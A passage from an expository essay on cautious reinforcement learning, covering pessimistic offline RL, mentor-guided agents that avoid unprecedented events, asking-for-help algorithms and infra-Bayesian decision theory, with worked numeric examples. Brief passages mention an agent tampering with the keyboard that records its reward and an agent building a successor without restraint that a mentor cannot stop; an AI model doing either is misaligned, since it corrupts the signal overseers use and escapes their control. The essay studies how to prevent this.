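The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is never positive either, because the estimates are never too high. The shortfall is therefore at most the first bracket, the amount by which the agent underestimates the best policy.

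So the data need to cover only the best policy well. If the true values lie within the robot's allowances, the bound is at most twice the allowance for the best route, which is 0.2 if the robot has data from 100 trips on that route and 1.0 if it has data from 4. An agent that chooses by plain averages needs good data on every policy, because any poorly tested one may look best by luck, as in the optimizer's curse.

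For plans with many steps, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes a pessimistic form of value iteration. It works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty from the value of each action *a* in each state *s*:

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\frac{C\,H\log(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the permitted chance of error, *C* is a constant, and *n*(*s*, *a*) is how often the data contain that action in that state. Four times as many records halve the penalty. An action that never appears gets the same penalty as one that appears once, which is 113 with 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and *C* = 1. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total reward for a run can't exceed 10, far less than the penalty. The agent therefore avoids untried actions wherever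 it has a tried alternative, and its policy stays close to what the data cover.

Penalties this large are also impractical. The agent would need nearly 13,000 records of taking an action in a given state before the penalty fell below 1, so a designer would probably use a much smaller constant and give up the formal guarantee. Cui and colleagues' results with DR-SAC are some evidence that caution can work with recorded data, though their method used an uncertainty set rather than a count of visits.

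### An agent that respects precedent

The robust planners described earlier need approximate transition probabilities for every state. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that an agent could learn these only by entering the failure states it is supposed to avoid. They designed an idealized agent that doesn't need these probabilities and learns from a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

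Their agent has a list of world-models. Each describes how the environment responds to actions, and the response may depend on everything that has happened so far. The list may be infinite, as long as one could number its members. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more. It then ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a chosen share β. This top set, *M*^β, is its uncertainty set, and it follows the maximin policy for that set:

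$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu\in M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$$

Values run from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent has four models and two plans (invented numbers):

| World-model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Value of the novel plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value of the familiar plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The novel plan has an average value of 0.788, so an ordinary Bayesian agent would choose it. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on whether β is above or below 0.90, the combined weight of A and B. With β at 0.85, the top set contains A and B, and the novel plan's worst value is 0.8, so the pessimistic agent also chooses it. With β at 0.95, the agent has to include C, which lowers the worst value to 0.1, so the agent chooses the familiar plan.

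This set shrinks as evidence accumulates, unlike a set with a fixed radius. Suppose the agent observes something that is three times as likely under A and B as under C and D. The weights of A and B then add up to 0.96, so even at β = 0.95 the agent drops C and takes up the novel plan. But if the agent won't try the plan itself, such evidence has to come from somewhere else.

**When the agent asks.** The agent also has a set of models of the mentor, with weights that it updates whenever it watches the mentor act. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes *X*, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It compares *X* with *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It hands the step to the mentor if

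$$X>Y+Z$$

where *Z* is a random positive number, for instance one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also hands over whenever *Y* is 0, meaning that every policy might be worthless.

In the example with β at 0.95, *Y* is 0.5. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would carry out the novel plan. Then *X* is 0.9 with probability 0.60, and *Z* is small enough in 20 percent of those cases. *X* is 0.8 with probability 0.30, and *Z* is small enough in 15 percent of those. The agent therefore hands over with probability 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.165, or about one step in six. The mentor then tries the plan, and the agent learns from the result. The agent explores this way because it is optimistic about the mentor, though it remains pessimistic when choosing its own actions.

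Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Roughly, any model that stays in the top set eventually makes correct predictions about the policies the agent keeps observing. If the mentor still seemed clearly better, the agent would keep asking and learning what the mentor can do, so the mentor's advantage can't last. Both results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes. Traps rule out general regret bounds in environments this varied.

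The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. An event *E* is any property of the history up to and including the agent's latest action. The proof imagines a twin of the true world-model that makes identical predictions until *E* happens and predicts zero reward forever after. As long as *E* has not happened, no observation can favor the true model over its twin, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, *c*. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the top set, any policy that brings about *E* now has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks something else or, if every policy has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor. If *w* is the prior weight of the true model, then

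$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\ge1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

The designer doesn't have to define *E* or even think of it. This improves on the methods discussed so far, which protect only against cases that someone put into the set. But the agent's models must include programs that can detect *E* within their limits on time and memory, because the twin is such a program.

High confidence requires a very high β. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1, β must be at least 0.99995 for a 95 percent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If this raises *w* to 0.5, a β of 0.9975 is enough for the same guarantee.

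A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never does something the mentor would never do, provided its models can represent that event. It can still do better than the mentor. Suppose a mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that at any β their agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run. The agent can prefer heads because the mentor has taken both actions.

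No one knows how far a pessimistic agent would surpass a human mentor on real tasks. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, and that a 99 percent pessimistic agent would exploit those patterns. They also argue informally about an agent that could raise its reward by tampering with the keyboard on which an operator types its score. The agent's observations fit both a model where reward is the number typed and one where reward is the operator's satisfaction. If both models are in its top set, the pessimistic agent judges tampering by the second, under which tampering is worth little. An ordinary Bayesian agent might tamper just to find out which model was right.

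### What the precedent theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list. If that environment's weight *w* is zero, the bound guarantees nothing, a problem discussed in the next section. Listing every environment that a computer program could simulate makes the assumption very weak, but it also makes the agent harder to compute.

Even an approximate version with a short list needs far too much computation to run. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm evaluates every possible history up to a horizon that depends on the discount factor and the permitted error. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. If each step has only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁴ histories, or about 5 × 10³⁹. They present the agent as an ideal that may inspire workable approximations and report no experiments.

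The mentor has to be safe, but doesn't have to recognize every danger. If a careful driver has never driven down a towpath, the robot has a reason to keep off it, whether or not the driver knows that the bank is crumbling. This is an advantage over systems in which a supervisor has to spot and block each bad action. But if the driver once mistakenly cuts across a playground without hurting anyone, crossing the playground has a precedent, and the guarantee about its first occurrence no longer applies. A designer could treat the second crossing as a new event, but that event takes slightly longer to describe, so its twin would probably start with less weight and need a higher β.

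The agent also treats every new event as potentially ruinous, including good ones. When the city opens a bridge, a sufficiently pessimistic robot won't cross it on its own initiative until the mentor has. Waiting does little harm with a bridge, but it severely limits an agent that is supposed to discover new medicines. Some new events can't be avoided, such as the robot's millionth step. All policies then have a worst-case value of 0, and the robot asks for help it doesn't need.

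Novelty is also an imperfect sign of danger because familiar actions can become dangerous. If the mentor has always steered around a glass bus shelter, the robot may avoid that spot without any concept of glass. But if workmen put up a glass wall overnight across pavement that the robot has used a hundred times, and its sensors don't register the change, driving on is still a familiar action. The theorem only restrains the agent from doing new things, so it doesn't help when the world changes in a way the agent can't observe.

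### Caution from a single average

Ebtekar and Cohen get similar behavior from an ordinary Bayesian average, without taking a worst case over models. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. An agent that has learned to expect rewards near 1 therefore has little to gain from a change and much to lose. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 0.5, a novel one is worth 0.9, and *L* is 999. The agent prefers the familiar plan if it assigns a probability of more than about 4 in 10,000 to the novel plan leading to −999 forever. It hands control to a mentor if even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less.

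The fear of new events comes from the prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a program can simulate. Some of these programs behave normally until a certain event and then pay −*L* forever. A program's weight halves with each additional bit in its length, so the agent fears most the events that are simple to describe. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects an event, the agent can't cause the event for the *n*-th time without a mentor unless

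$$n\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-K-C}$$

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the agent can't do so before the event's 37th occurrence, so the mentors must have caused it at least 36 times. A single slip by a mentor therefore does much less damage than it might with a lower *L*. This bound doesn't contain the weight of the true environment, which made β so demanding in Cohen and Hutter's theorem.

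But covering events ten bits more complex requires an *L* about a thousand times as large, and the bound on how often the agent hands over control out of fear grows in proportion to *L*. With *L* at 999, γ at 0.9 and a weight of 0.01 for the true environment, that bound is about 46,000 steps over the agent's life.

From time to time, the agent also lets a randomly chosen mentor act for a period, so that it learns what the mentors can do. It starts such a period with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, and the periods slowly get longer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor, in the first *T* steps, then grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3). Cohen and Hutter gave no such rate. But the mentors have to keep acting for a long time. Under the recommended schedule, with γ = 0.9, they control more than half the steps around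 step 1,000, about a fifth around step 1 million and 3 percent around step 1 billion.

The agent's prior still has to include the true environment, and its mentors have to be safe. No computer can run the agent exactly, and the agent also avoids harmless novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

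### Advice that reveals which actions are safe

A year before Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy proved a regret bound that allows for traps, but only for a narrower class of environments. The environment is one of a finite number *N* of MDPs, each with finitely many states and actions. In every round, the agent either acts or lets an advisor act. The advisor never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability, but it may otherwise perform badly.

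The agent draws a hypothesis with probability proportional to its current weight and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a period. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act and watches. It discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold.

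This solves the two-lever problem. Under one hypothesis, the left lever is safe and the advisor pulls it. Under the other, the right lever is safe and the advisor pulls that one. The agent can't rule out that either lever is deadly, so it delegates. If the advisor pulls the right lever, the agent can reject the hypothesis that the left one is safe. From then on it pulls the right lever itself, with no regret.

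In general, the bound on regret per round shrinks with the fourth root of the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations grows at the same rate. A horizon 16 times as long therefore halves the bound and doubles the number of delegations. Regret is measured against the best policy, not just the advisor's, so an advisor who is safe but makes little progress most of the time is good enough. The agent also does not have to treat new events as bad, because it only needs to know that the advisor might have taken the same action.

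These results depend on the list of hypotheses being short, because the bound on regret grows slightly faster than *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. Going from 10 hypotheses to 100 makes the bound more than 30 times as large. The list must also include the true MDP and a correct model of the advisor, and the designer has to fix the horizon in advance.

### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

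*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has no list of world-models. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, so its chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Ordinary guarantees are therefore too weak, because they let the number of mistakes grow as long as the average falls. The total risk added by the agent's mistakes has to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

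The agent relies on similarity. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action for input *x*, and μ(*x*, *a*) the payoff of action *a* there. The assumption, called local generalization, is that using the mentor's answer for a similar input *x*′ costs little:

$$\left|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\right|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

*L* is now a constant that limits how fast the cost grows with distance.

This is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, *L* is 1, and the line consists of 1,000 sections, each with its own correct action. The agent can't use an answer in one section to infer the correct action in another. A wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that round by at most 0.0005, and by 0.00025 on average. An agent that asks 100 questions in 100,000 rounds has to guess in at least 900 sections, so it acts wrongly in about 45,000 rounds. Its chance of survival is then roughly 1 in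 75,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case every agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm assigns weights to the policies in the class and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor, much as Exp3 lowers the weight of actions that incur losses, so mistakes become rare. Before taking an action, it also asks for help if the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action, which limits the harm from each mistake. As the number of rounds grows, both the added chance of catastrophe and the rate of questions go to zero.

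Unfortunately, they may do so very slowly. If each input consists of *n* numbers, the bounds shrink as follows, leaving out logarithms:

| Numbers per input | Rounds needed to halve the added risk | Rounds needed to halve the rate of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as many | 64 times as many |
| 3 | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| 10 | 2.1 million times | 4.4 trillion times |

These are upper bounds, so an agent may do better in practice. But a camera image has far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee is useful only if a few features capture what matters, including the differences between dangerous situations and safe ones. To a robot that can't detect glass, a stretch of pavement blocked by a glass wall looks identical to an open one, so the distance between them is zero. Local generalization then fails, because the mentor's advice for one is disastrous for the other.

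Designers also want an agent to do useful work, which a robot that stays safe by never leaving the depot doesn't do. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to MDPs in which the agent has to earn rewards, may fall into traps and never gets a reset. There may be infinitely many states, so the agent can't ask once in each, as it could in Kosoy's setting. They show that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of questions goes to zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows its own path, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing as well as it can from there.

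The agent needs no prior over environments and no Bayesian calculation, but it is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible. Under the regret bound, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) also does without the mentor. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar conditions and behaves unpredictably elsewhere. Each round, it can use this policy or abstain. It measures unfamiliarity by distance from a familiar point and acts cautiously when that distance is large. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret goes to zero, though the bound again grows exponentially with the number of features.

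Abstaining would also let the robot survive the two-lever problem, but the robot would never earn anything unless it already knew a safe lever. This is why the agent needs a working policy to begin with. Abstaining also works only if doing nothing is safe. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait on a pavement, but not in the middle of a railway crossing.

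## What if the truth lies outside every model the agent can hold?

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem and Kosoy's regret bound both assume realizability. A Bayesian agent meets this condition if its prior has a "grain of truth", meaning it gives the true environment any positive weight. As Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), such an agent's predictions eventually match what happens, provided it sticks to one policy. If the true environment starts with zero weight, its weight stays at zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies existing weights.

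An agent smaller than its world can't expect its prior to have a grain of truth. A robot's exact model of a city would have to include every driver, every thief and the computer running the model. If a thief has a perfect model of the robot, the robot can't have a perfect model of the thief, because that model would include a perfect model of the robot itself.

The truth can lie outside an agent's models even when its opponent is an equally capable agent. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. For example, if the class contains the strategies that look back at most three rounds, a player who wants to learn which of them she faces has to remember more than three rounds.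 If Alice and Bob both learn this way, each uses a strategy outside the class the other assumed. Finding a general and natural class that contains a strategy that can learn to do well against all its members is still an open problem.

A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes identify a process that it can't simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are extremely hard to compute for large networks. But an agent that submits a fully connected network of 50 points will get 50 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it can identify the function with a single query. A reply conceded the point but called such cases contrived. It is hard to imagine a list of hypotheses that people could write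 down and a machine could learn from that also includes an exact description of the universe.

### Growing certain of something false

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair or that it lands heads 95 percent of the time. In fact, it lands heads 70 percent of the time. If the agent starts with even odds and sees 70 heads in 100 flips, it will favor the fair coin by about 30 billion to one.

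Now someone offers the agent a bet on every flip that wins 1 on tails and loses 0.80 on heads. The agent expects to gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 per flip, so it accepts. It actually loses 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26 per flip on average, and more flips only make it more certain that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 flips about once in 25,000 tries, so a statistician who checked the model against the data would reject it. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

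The obvious remedy is a broader prior. If the agent starts by treating every bias as equally likely, then by Laplace's rule of succession the chance of heads after *h* heads in *n* flips is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here that is 71/102, or about 0.70, so the agent refuses the bet.

But this prior still assumes that the flips are independent. Gelb gives the example of a sequence with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the run of 16 heads, the agent has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and puts the chance of another at 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails, and the agent needs 11 of them before its estimate falls to one half. In the following run of 64 heads, it needs 21 heads before its estimate rises back to one half. A gambler who knows the pattern and offers even bets only at the start of each run will win every time.

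### Hypotheses that leave something open

An agent could add this pattern to its prior, but there will always be others. It could also use hypotheses that describe only part of the world, such as "every second flip is heads", which makes no claim about the flips in between. This hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second flip is heads. It can be true even if the rest of the sequence is too complex for the agent to model. The agent then judges each action by its lowest average payoff under any distribution in the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

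The mathematics of such sets is called imprecise probability and has a long pedigree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. A closed and convex set is called a credal set. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures never changes a decision based on the worst case, because a mixture can't have a lower average than the worst of its parts.

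*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city setting its traffic lights. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but nobody can predict how they will divide them between the beach and the cinema, and the split may depend on the lights. Suppose there are 1,000 trips a day, and the lights are red for 30 seconds of every minute on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road. In Kosoy's simple model, which has no queues, the average waits are 7.5 and 13.3 seconds. In the worst case, everyone goes to the cinema and the total wait is about 13,300 seconds a day, so a cautious planner shortens the longer wait. The planner has to learn the total number of trips but doesn't need a theory of how people choose.

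Gelb uses a bet against a predictor called Omega to illustrate what can happen when someone cleverer models the agent. Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Whatever single distribution Bob holds over the answers and Omega's choice, one of the two answers looks at least 50 percent likely, so some bet looks profitable. But Omega can predict how Bob will bet and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.475 per round. An agent whose hypothesis allows any way of picking the question sees that every such bet loses money on average in the worst case, so it declines.

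Like the guard with two doors, Bob could escape by flipping a coin that Omega can't predict. He would then be right half the time and gain 5 cents per round whichever question he got. The example therefore shows that a single distribution fails only when the agent has no private source of randomness. A program may well lack one if its opponent has a copy of its code.

### Why separate updates can break a plan

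An agent with a set of models also has to decide how to learn from what it sees. The natural method, updating each model by Bayes' rule and then taking the worst case again, can go wrong. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (known online as Diffractor) gave an example in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent can't put odds on which environment it is in and has to commit to a definite answer for each side of the coin:

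| Answer to heads | Answer to tails | Average in Copy | Average in Reverse Heads | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. Suppose it lands heads. Both environments gave that a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule changes nothing about either. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, and saying "tails" is worth 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If someone offers it an extra 0.01 for saying "heads", it will accept, although a plan that includes accepting guarantees only 0.255 instead of 0.5.

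This is dynamic inconsistency. The agent abandons its earlier plan even though the plan already allowed for everything the agent has since learned. Raiffa's two packages of bets posed the same kind of difficulty.

### The update that keeps account of the other branch

Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesianism, repairs this by adding a number to each distribution. According to the introduction, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems. In the AXRP podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described the aim as a theory of reinforcement learning for agents that can't assume the environment is among their hypotheses.

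In the simplified form used by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the basic object is an affine measure. It consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset *b*, neither of which is negative. If *f* gives the total reward for each history, the affine measure assigns it the value

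$$a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$$

An infradistribution Ψ is a set of affine measures, and its lower expectation is the lowest value that any of them assigns:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f]=\inf_{a\in\Psi}a(f)$$

The agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, the lower expectation is the ordinary worst case over a set of distributions.

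The offset matters once the agent observes something. Let *L* be 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the rest, and let *g* be the reward under the agent's plan. The update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)g]\big)$$

The first part removes the histories that the observation ruled out. The second part takes the reward that the plan would have earned on those histories and adds it to the offset.

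In the coin game, both environments start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent would have said "tails" had it landed tails. Each environment keeps a scale of 0.5. In Copy, the tails branch would have paid 1 with probability 0.5, so the offset becomes 0.5. In Reverse Heads it would have paid 0.5 with probability 0.5, so the offset becomes 0.25. The two answers now have these lower expectations, with Copy first in each pair:

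$$\text{“heads”: }\min\{0.5\cdot1+0.5,\;\;0.5\cdot0+0.25\}=0.25$$

$$\text{“tails”: }\min\{0.5\cdot0+0.5,\;\;0.5\cdot1+0.25\}=0.5$$

The agent says "tails", as planned, and the two values are the same as in the table. The last step rescales everything so that a reward of 0 in every history has a lower expectation of 0, and a reward of 1 in every history has a lower expectation of 1. In this example, it subtracts 0.25 from each offset and then divides the scales and offsets by 0.5. Both environments then have a scale of 1, with an offset of 0.5 for Copy and 0 for Reverse Heads. The agent still prefers "tails", by 0.5 to 0.

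The offset counts reward from a branch that did not happen because that reward shows how well the plan was protected against each environment. The agent's answer to tails did well in Copy, so Reverse Heads is the greater threat to the plan, and the answer to heads should guard against it. If the agent would have answered "heads" to tails, the offsets would be 0 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads, and the better answer to heads would be "heads", by 0.25 to 0. So the right choice depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Someone who thinks that only the remaining outcomes should matter will see this as a defect, but holding that view means accepting the broken plan.

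Infra-Bayesianism also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A classical mixture averages affine measures with weights, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture puts them into one set without weights, and the agent judges each action by its worst case across the set. If the agent gives Copy a weight of *w*, always saying "tails" is worth 0.75 − 0.25*w* and naming the side that came up is worth 0.25 + 0.75*w*, so the agent prefers to name the side only when *w* is above one half. With a Knightian mixture there is no *w*, and the agent always says "tails". A designer can nest one kind of mixture inside the other. If only one affine measure is left, its offset is the same for every action, so the agent chooses as it would under Bayes' rule.

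### What such an agent can learn

An agent with partial hypotheses can't aim to match the best action in hindsight, because it may never learn enough to predict the outcomes. Kosoy compares it with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will do within its limits. If *V*\* is the highest average reward that such an agent could guarantee in one round, the regret over *T* rounds is

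$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]$$

This is a weaker standard. If one route guarantees 0.4 and another guarantees 0.3 but happens to yield 0.7 every day, an agent that always gets 0.4 has no regret. Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves, for a broad family of problems in which the possible outcomes depend linearly on the action, that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the regret per round is about a tenth as large.

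*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a much wider range of problems. Nature may react to everything that has happened, as long as each outcome comes from the set that the true hypothesis allows. In one example, a household robot has fixed probabilities for its own movements and for objects, but only a set of possibilities for what people will do. The paper's upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than *T* raised to some power below 1.

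For robust MDPs with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, their bound grows with *H*√(*S*³*AT*), while an earlier one grows with *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3). The new bound is better once there are enough episodes. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that takes about 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm would also take too long to run, and they leave open whether a fast one can do as well.

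Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case, in which the unknown hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The simplest version starts with a very small set of options for nature. It picks the action whose worst outcome among those options is best, repeats it for a block of rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside what those options allow, it enlarges the set. The agent therefore doesn't spend time learning about options that nature never uses. This version has a regret of about *T*^(2/3), and a refined one reaches the square root of *T*. Several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so the method may be hard to extend without giving up speed or accepting approximations.

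Such a learner is pessimistic about what nature will do within the set but optimistic about how large the set is. It learns that a terrible outcome is possible only when that outcome occurs. The agent can recover in a bandit problem, where each round starts afresh, but not in a world with traps, which these regret bounds don't cover.

All of them also assume that some hypothesis on the list is true. This assumption is much weaker than ordinary realizability, because the hypothesis only has to be right about the part of the world it describes. A designer could satisfy it trivially by including the hypothesis that anything can happen, but under that hypothesis every action has the same worst case, so the guarantee is useless. It is hard to find partial descriptions that are both true and informative enough to act on.

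### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues present their program as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no states, so only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next. It stores only the affine measures that can determine a worst case, much as one can store a polygon by its corners. With a single measure, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent on four standard bandit problems.

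One test had two arms that pay 1 or 0. The chance of a payment can change every round, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The classical agents each assumed one extreme combination of probabilities, and those that favored the first arm could do worse. At worst, the infra-Bayesian agent falls short of the better arm by 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second arm. Neither agent learns anything, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

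They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which an open box holds $1 and a closed box holds $10 only if a predictor expected the agent to take just the closed box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking the closed box alone yields 10α on average and taking both yields 1 + 10(1 − α), so taking one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly throughout. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test involved no Knightian uncertainty. Any agent that compares whole policies by their expected payoff would get the same result.

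The most informative test is the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has some chance of a reward of −1,000 each time the agent pulls it. The infra-Bayesian agent has a Knightian mixture of safe and risky worlds, and ordinary even odds within each about which arm pays better. The Bayesian agents put a probability on the world being risky. These are the results for agents that always pick the arm they currently value most:

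| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, without knowing the odds. The Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior did far worse. It did hardly any better with Thompson sampling, which makes an agent explore by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs.

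This protection lowers the agent's reward in safe worlds. The paper doesn't give the number of pulls or the chance of a catastrophe, but its regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. The better arm yields 0.4 more reward per pull in a safe world, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It evidently worked out which arm was better and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would have been the trap. Avoiding that arm also kept the agent from learning that the world was safe.

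The title's claim that these agents "outperform classical RL" holds only in a narrow sense. On problems small enough to describe in a few lines, the infra-Bayesian agent beat Bayesian agents with wrong priors, but it tied with a well-informed Bayesian agent and lost badly where the danger was rare. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret is still linear and that larger problems remain open. They have shown that the update rule can run on a computer and does what the theory predicts in these cases.

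### Would a broader prior do the same work?

A Bayesian can reply that the agent failed in the trap bandit because it put the chance of a risky world too low, at 0.01, and that choosing a better number requires no new theory. If the inferred figures are right, the trapped arm averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world, which is 9.6 worse than the other arm. In a safe world, it is 0.4 better. A Bayesian therefore avoids the trapped arm whenever the chance of a risky world is above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 percent. A designer who had no idea which kind of world to expect, and so put the chance at one half, would have built an agent almost as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one, and that agent would have given up nearly as much reward in safe worlds. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also gets its caution from an ordinary average over a prior that includes disasters.

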